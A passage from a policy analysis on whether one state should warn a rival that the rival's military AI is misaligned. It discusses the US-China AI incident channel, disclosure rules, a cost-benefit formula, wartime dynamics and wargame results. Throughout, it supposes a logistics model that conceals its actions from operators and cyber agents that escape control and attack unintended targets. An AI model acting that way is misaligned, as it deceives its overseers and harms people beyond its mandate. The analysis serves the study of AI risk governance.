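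Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence, alongside farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations. The Chinese account again leaves out the incident channel, and the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

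American officials said more in interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least minimal limits on superintelligence, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI and no autonomous AI in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this position. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

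The understanding on military AI could still help A. If both leaders have said that humans must stay in charge of military decisions, a model that hides its actions from its operators is a problem by B's own standard. A could raise the subject on that basis without accusing B of anything.

The next likely occasion for news about the incident channel is the G20 summit near Miami, which Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026), AI and other new technologies form one of the summit's three main themes. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any news about the channel would more likely come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi than from the summit.

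### Three messages the line might carry

| Message | Support in the public texts |
|---|---|
| One of our AI agents is out of control and may reach your systems | Strong. Every version of the agreement covers it |
| One of your agents is inside our systems | Fairly strong. It is an AI incident by any ordinary meaning, though Report's version of Bessent's speech would leave it out |
| We examined your model and it conceals what it does | Weak. Nothing has happened yet that either government would call an incident |

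A's finding about the logistics model belongs in the last row, because A's testers saw the behaviour in a mock depot. The September texts don't forbid such a message, but they have no clause on volunteering information like the one in the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement.

If B's cyber agents broke into A's networks, A could send the message in the middle row and describe only what its own defenders had seen, without revealing the theft of the weights. A might even add the conditions under which the agents seem to misbehave, as if it had worked them out from the intrusion. B's engineers might see through this if the description were too good to have come from the intrusion alone. A would also have to wait for a break-in, which an early warning is meant to prevent.

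If the two countries do use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing models, A could pass on a general test for concealed steps there rather than over the line, much as the United States once described the idea of nuclear locks to Moscow.

### What would make the line work

Two experts have suggested different thresholds for using the line. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the line to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, for example if an AI system knocked a hospital offline in a cyberattack that nobody intended. The national-security threshold negotiators discussed in September could fall between these or above both.

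If the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal had instead involved an American agent entering a Chinese company or government site, Triolo's threshold would have required a call for both, and Chan's for neither, since neither did serious damage. Whether looking at a government statistics portal counts as a matter of national security would depend on the political mood in Beijing at the time. A high threshold would keep the line from filling up with trivial reports. But minor incidents are the ones where a warning comes early enough to help, and reporting them would give both sides practice.

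Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. An American official can't alert China to an incident that no company has reported, and OpenAI took weeks to tell even Australia about the Medicare breach. But this condition applies mostly to messages about a country's own models. A's intelligence service already knows about the fault in B's model, so A doesn't need a company to report it.

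Staffing for the line is also undecided. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end". So far the negotiators have been Bessent and He, who both handle economic policy. A message about a military supply model sent to China's economic ministries would have to pass through several offices with reasons to soften it before reaching an engineer with access to the model.

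A military route exists and might suit the example better. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A joint military working group on crisis communication and prevention then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). Such a group would deliver A's message to the model's owner. But military officers may be the least inclined to take advice from their main opponent about their own equipment, and their channels exist to deal with ships and aircraft. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

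Neither government has said what the side that receives an alert must do, and the public texts do not require it to confirm receipt, investigate, switch the system off, report back or keep the message secret. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, supported a hotline but thought it unclear how either side would assure the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack. That problem arises mostly when a country reports its own runaway agent. A country that reports a fault in the other's model must instead show that the warning itself is not an attack.

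The lack of a secrecy rule may be the most important gap for A. Triolo said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If B could publish A's message as proof of espionage, A would have good reason never to send one. A rule that neither side will publish what it receives on the line or use it against the sender would remove part of that risk.

Expectations for the line are modest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". They may be right, but adding the missing clauses on secrecy and scope would be a smaller commitment than an arms control treaty and would not require either country to slow its AI work.

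### American rules for an official with a finding

An American official who learned of the fault from stolen weights would be holding classified information. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, covers intelligence sources and methods as well as foreign relations, and a finding like this involves both. A federal statute makes it a crime for a government employee to give classified information to someone they know represents a foreign government, unless the president or the head of the department has specifically authorised it. An analyst who warned a Chinese counterpart without that authorisation could go to prison, even if they were sincerely worried about a runaway model.

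The same rules let an agency head declassify a finding or approve its release to a foreign government, and the president can simply tell the other side. In May 2017 Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence that an ally had reportedly supplied. His advisers said he had the authority to do so, and critics objected mainly that it was reckless. In an emergency, the classification order also lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearance when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland. That provision would cover rogue cyber agents heading for American hospitals, but not false stock counts in a Chinese depot.

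None of this obliges anyone to warn. The closest American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, which gives intelligence agencies a "duty to warn" when they acquire credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The intended victim need not be American. The agency can warn either the victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim, which could include a hostile government. Under the directive, officials who are unsure whether the information meets the threshold should lean towards warning.

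The logistics model fails nearly every part of this test. Omitting steps from reports threatens nobody with violence, and if the model's errors got soldiers killed, the deaths would be accidental. The "impending" requirement is also a problem, since A knows the conditions that bring out the fault but not when they will next arise. The cyber agents come closer. If A learned that a particular agent was about to shut down a particular hospital, the threat would be specific and impending, and the remaining question would be whether a machine's action is an "intentional" killing. The directive's drafters presumably had terrorists and assassins in mind. A lawyer could argue either way about a model with a hidden objective that involved harming people, and the directive's lean towards warning might decide the matter. A backdoor that a third country had planted in order to kill people would meet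 the test much more easily, because a human being would intend the deaths.

Even when the duty applies, the agency can waive it. The directive lists several grounds, including that the victim already knows of the threat, that the victim is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, and that there is no reasonable way to warn them. The most relevant ground here is that a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations. An agency that had stolen a rival's military model and still had access to the network it came from would surely invoke it. ICD 191 still requires the agency to consider a warning and to have a senior official approve a decision to withhold one. The software-flaw process might never require either step for this kind of finding.

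Executive Order 14409, from 2026, covers the assessment of AI models in classified settings. Unless such an order expressly provides for telling a foreign government, the ordinary limits on disclosure apply to the findings. Classified testing may therefore slow warnings, since every result must be declassified before it can be shared. CAISI's published tests of Chinese open-weight models avoid this problem.

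### Chinese rules

China's reporting rules require organisations to inform the state. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident and most other network operators have four. The measures mainly cover harm to the reporting organisation's own systems and data, so a company whose agent had broken into somebody else's server might not think they apply. The 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. This duty concerns what a model says to users, so it does not cover a supply model that conceals its steps.

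On paper, this still partly meets Triolo's condition, perhaps more fully than the American rules do. But as the Delo commentary noted, companies in both countries tell their governments too little. None of these rules requires the Chinese government to pass a report on to another country.

A Chinese intelligence officer who found a hidden objective in an American military model would face limits much like those on the American official. The finding would very probably be a state secret, and Chinese criminal law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets to foreigners. Agencies must follow official procedures to share one. China has published no counterpart to ICD 191, so the officer would have no rule requiring the agency to consider a warning. A private Chinese researcher who found a fault in an American open-weight model would be freer to disclose it, though an official might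 treat it as a security flaw and apply the 2021 limits on telling anyone abroad except the maker.

### Whether any rule settles the matter

Neither country has a published rule that generally requires its government to tell a rival that the rival's model is misaligned. ICD 191 could require it in one narrow case, when American intelligence agencies know of a specific, impending and intended killing, but they could still stay silent to protect sources. The incident channel may eventually require each side to report its own runaway systems, but it has no public rules yet.

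Officials below the top may not send such a warning on their own authority, but Trump or Xi could approve one in an afternoon, and no treaty or domestic law described here would stop them. The rules therefore mostly determine who has to be persuaded. By default, a classified finding stays secret until someone senior acts. If the channel's rules allowed either side to report a suspected fault in the other's model, that would not declassify anything, but an official who wanted to warn the other side could cite the provision when asking for permission.

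## What war does to the choice

The discussion so far mostly concerns peacetime. If A and B went to war, B's logistics model would be supplying the troops fighting A, and B's cyber agents would be attacking A's networks under orders. Fear of an uncontrolled AI could still lead A to warn B, but probably only if the danger looked about as bad as losing the war. If the fault only made B's supply figures wrong, A would almost certainly keep quiet and exploit it.

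### The formula in wartime

War most obviously changes two inputs of the break-even formula. The value of using the fault, V, rises because false supply figures could now decide a battle. The chance that B believes a warning, b, falls because enemies at war routinely deceive each other. Suppose V rises from 3 to 30 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.2, with the other inputs unchanged. By warning B, A then gains 0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 80 units for every disaster that would otherwise happen, and loses 30 + 2 + 1 = 33 units whether or not one would. A should warn B only if p, the chance of a shared disaster, is above about 41%, compared with 3% in peacetime.

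War would probably change the other inputs too. The table starts from the 41% and changes one more input at a time. Like the earlier numbers, these are invented.

| Input | What war might do to it | Change | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, share of risk B removes | B can't spare the model or the engineers | 0.4 to 0.2 | 82.5% |
| S, cost of exposing sources | A's access to B's networks now gives notice of attacks | 2 to 10 | 51% |
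| G, gain to B | A sounder model helps B's forces fight A | 1 to 10 | 52.5% |
| L, A's loss | The disaster could lead to nuclear war | 1,000 to 5,000 | 8% |

If f, S and G all changed in this way and L did not, the break-even p would be 125%, so A would stay silent even if the disaster were certain. If L changed as well, the break-even p would be 25%. A's choice therefore depends mostly on whether the fault could harm A much more than B is already trying to.

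The 41% is too high in one respect, because the simple formula counts V as lost even if B ignores the warning and keeps using the faulty model, which A could then go on exploiting. If A loses V and G only when B believes the warning, the break-even p is about 10%, or about 20% with S at 10. The same correction gave 2% in peacetime, so war still raises the threshold about fivefold.

In wartime, A can also deal with the danger by bombing the data centres that run B's agents or wiping their servers, which it couldn't easily do in peacetime. That wouldn't stop copies that had already spread, but if the model was still confined to B's data centres, A's generals would probably rather attack them than ask B to fix the model.

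Even a warning that B believed might come too late. In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, missed an incoming Iraqi missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Israel, which also used Patriots, had told the United States about the problem two weeks earlier. The Americans believed the Israelis and corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the strike. In the meantime, they had warned crews against "very long" running times without saying how long that was. Israel was a friendly country, and its warning concerned ordinary software, which engineers can repair much more reliably than a language model.

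### Why the danger grows as well

War would also make a disaster more likely. CNAS argues that conflict puts models in situations unlike their training, where hidden misalignment tends to surface, while an enemy is trying to disrupt them. Military work also requires a model to keep secrets and deceive people when its operators authorise it, so developers can't simply train it to be honest with everyone. As models improve, commanders have more reason to connect them to command systems and the open internet, and a war would leave less time for objections.

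Suppose war raises the chance that B's operations bring out the fault from 50% to 90%, the chance that B's agents then enter A's systems from 20% to 60%, and the chance that they do disastrous damage from 30% to 50%. Then p is 27%, nine times its peacetime value. That is below the 41% threshold but well above the corrected threshold of 10%, so A's decision could depend on how it counted the loss from a warning that B ignored.

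The middle figure is harder to interpret in wartime, because B's cyber agents are supposed to break into A's systems. A should count only the damage that misaligned agents would do beyond what obedient ones would have done. This extra damage might be negative, since agents that stray from their targets may attack A less effectively. It would be large if the agents attacked hospitals or nuclear command systems that B had told them to leave alone, or kept attacking after a ceasefire. B's leaders would want to prevent those things too, which gives A its best argument for a warning.

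*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the main ways scholars expect AI to cause escalation: miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled fighting, and systems that bypass the points at which a person might have stopped. It also notes that these arguments generally make strongly pessimistic assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. An army that distrusts its own models might hold back instead of escalating. But B's army doesn't know about the fault, so it has no particular reason to be careful.

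A could also add to the danger by exploiting the fault. If A corrupted B's supply figures, and the same systems served B's missile forces, B's leaders might conclude that A was trying to disarm them before a nuclear strike. The United States and China have each said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, and that each had its own reasons for the policy. That may make the policy more likely to survive a war. However, a human who controls the launch still has to rely on reports, some of which AI systems may have written.

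### The Pentagon's wartime approach in peacetime

American policy already accepts some of this risk. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and AI agents that help with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The department's main generative AI platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at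 its launch in December 2025.

Suppose China found a fault in an American military model. The strategy makes such a fault more likely to reach American units, because they would have less time to test each model. It also makes the fault easier to remove, because the Department of War wants to be able to replace parts of its systems at commercial speed. A finding about one version might be worthless to China within weeks. This would lower V and raise f in the formula, and both changes favour a warning.

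The memorandum also tells officials to weigh "equities" and risks "as if we were at war". The American process for software flaws uses the same word for the interests that agencies weigh before disclosing one. The memorandum is about obstacles to fielding AI and doesn't mention warnings to rivals, but officials who followed its advice could easily apply a wartime V to a peacetime finding.

### Weaknesses that hurt one side or both

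During the Second World War, the Allies read much of the German military traffic enciphered on Enigma machines, and they carefully hid this. When decrypts revealed the location of a supply convoy bound for North Africa, they often sent an aircraft for the crews to see before attacking, so that the Germans and Italians would blame air reconnaissance. German officials investigated suspicious losses more than once and kept concluding that the cipher was secure. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to its Atlantic submarines' machines in February 1942, for other reasons, British codebreakers lost that traffic for about ten months. The secret became widely known only in 1974.

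The weakness in Enigma hurt only Germany and its partners, so the Allies had no reason to want it repaired. In the formula, p × L was zero and V was very large. A fault that makes B's logistics model miscount stock is very similar to the Enigma weakness. The main difference is that the Allies were reading real messages, whereas A would have to guess when B's model was concealing something.

Runaway agents are more like drifting naval mines, which can sink any ship, including those of the navy that laid them. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines requires an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a free-floating one within an hour of its owner losing control of it. Countries at war must also announce the location of minefields they no longer watch, as soon as military needs permit. Navies have often ignored these rules, but governments did agree that out-of-control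 weapons were worth regulating in wartime. The duties fall on the mine's owner, however, and nothing in the convention requires a navy to report a defect it discovers in the enemy's mines.

A later agreement on landmines, from 1996, requires the parties to a conflict to share their minefield records once active hostilities end. A could likewise wait for a ceasefire before telling B what it found. By then V would be much smaller, though not zero if A expected another war, and B might still be running the agents. Disclosure after a ceasefire seems more plausible than a warning during the fighting, but it would not prevent a disaster during the war.

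### Contacts that survived hostility and contacts that failed

Some governments have warned each other even when relations were very bad. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had notified the United States 30 minutes earlier through the nuclear risk reduction centres, which the two countries set up in the 1980s to exchange such notices. The Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice. At the time, Washington was arming Ukraine and had just allowed it to fire American missiles into Russia. The notice served Russia's own interests, since American satellites would detect the launch but could not tell whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

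The United States also warned two hostile governments about terrorism that year. It privately told Iran of an Islamic State threat before bombs killed more than 80 people in Kerman on 3 January 2024. Iran-backed groups were attacking American troops in Iraq and Syria at the time. In March it warned Russia of the plot that led to the Crocus City Hall attack, but Putin dismissed the warning. The United States was not openly at war with either country. Both warnings also concerned a third party that it was fighting, so it did not give up a weapon by sending them.

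Iran and the United States provide a closer example of a warning between countries that were fighting each other. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the next day Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance notice. President Trump publicly thanked Iran and said the notice had prevented casualties. Iran gave up surprise, probably because it wanted to retaliate without starting a larger war. The notice was about Iran's own attack and did not reveal a weakness in American weapons.

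These messages were short and factual, and each reduced the risk of a mistake or of deaths the sender didn't want. A warning about cyber agents could be just as short, but it would be less useful to A if B needed weeks of explanation to act on it.

Beijing has often cut contacts when relations were bad. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore military communication in November 2023, when President Biden met Xi near San Francisco, but contact remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In October 2025 the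 two defence ministers again agreed to set up military channels. Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted that such channels had existed for years but had at times fallen out of use.

The crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 could make these contacts more dependable. According to UA.News, the Pentagon said the two sides had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details of any agreement. Both governments are working towards a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* notes that the Chinese announcement of 26 September did not describe the new mechanism, and that the American statements after the summit did not mention it. UA.News and Diário de Notícias call the Washington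 talks the working group's first meeting, while Global Times calls them the fourth. Perhaps this was the group's first meeting since the presidents' understanding in September. The talks could lead to written rules, but they give no assurance that either side would answer a call during a war.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more optimistic about regular meetings. They recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on the US–China talks about safety at sea, which began in 1998. They think the two countries can sustain talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both. The maritime talks are running again, and a meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. But Beijing cancelled them in 2022, along with other meetings, over a dispute far short of war. Triolo told VOA that the new AI incident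 channel could remain useful during heightened tension, which is plausible if its messages protect both sides. A war over Taiwan would be a much harder test, and A would be unwise to wait until then to send an urgent warning.

### What players did in exercises

RAND has run the exercises closest to this question. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which groups played the American president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025.

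Players in all four runs called international cooperation, including with China, vital once they knew that the attacker was a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on this danger, set up in advance so that both sides would already know the subject. But if China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including in the Taiwan Strait. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

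This is good evidence that American officials and analysts would want to talk to Beijing about a rogue AI, but weaker evidence that they would want to during a war. The players were not already fighting China when they learned about the AI. They also knew for certain that AI agents were responsible, whereas a real government would get a disputed intelligence assessment while its forces were under attack. If that government had already begun to mobilise, it would have to reverse course to cooperate.

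The exercise has other limits. About a third of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. All of them played Americans, so nobody had to decide whether Beijing would answer a call from Washington. The scenario also didn't give them a secret about a Chinese model that they could have exploited, so they had no V to give up and lost very little by agreeing to cooperate.

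Another RAND exercise, "Two Moonshots", suggests that players' recommendations depend largely on how they see the danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which players learned of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, within a year. Players who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up their own. In the formula's terms, the first group put a high value on L and the second on G. War would probably strengthen the second group, because falling behind would then mean losing the war.

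Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, put 214 people with backgrounds in national security into 48 teams for a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The teams advised the American president, who used a new AI-enabled weapon that misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. About 94% of the teams that had started aggressively chose an aggressive response after the accident, as did about 65% of those that had started by trying to calm the crisis. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the accuracy of the weapon and the training of its crew made no significant difference. The accident involved A's own weapon, and the players leaned towards an American perspective. Still, the result suggests that knowing a machine was at fault doesn't necessarily calm people down.

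American and Chinese experts examined a similar accident in unofficial talks. In their exercise, an algorithm's mistake led a weapon from one fictional country to kill a pilot from another. According to an American participant in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), the group quickly saw that nobody in such a tense relationship would believe it was an accident. The experts then worked on standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents, so that a country could show what had gone wrong. This supports a low b in wartime, though it is one participant's recollection. A would face a slightly different problem, because it would be telling B that B's own system was at fault, which B could check if it had time.

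Exercises elsewhere give only hints. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players on the Chinese government's team typically acted more predictably than the American team and approached American companies about AI safety. This may reflect the players' views of China more than how its government would act. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France debated whether to keep intelligence about AI-enabled attacks among trusted countries or share it widely, even with possible adversaries. Their countries were not at war in the scenario, and the attackers were criminals, so sharing should have been easier than it would be for A.

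Players in one of the Robot Insurgency runs also thought that AI agents spreading so widely would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need a separate, trusted way to talk. If A kept its finding secret until B's agents were out of control, it might no longer have a safe way to send the warning.
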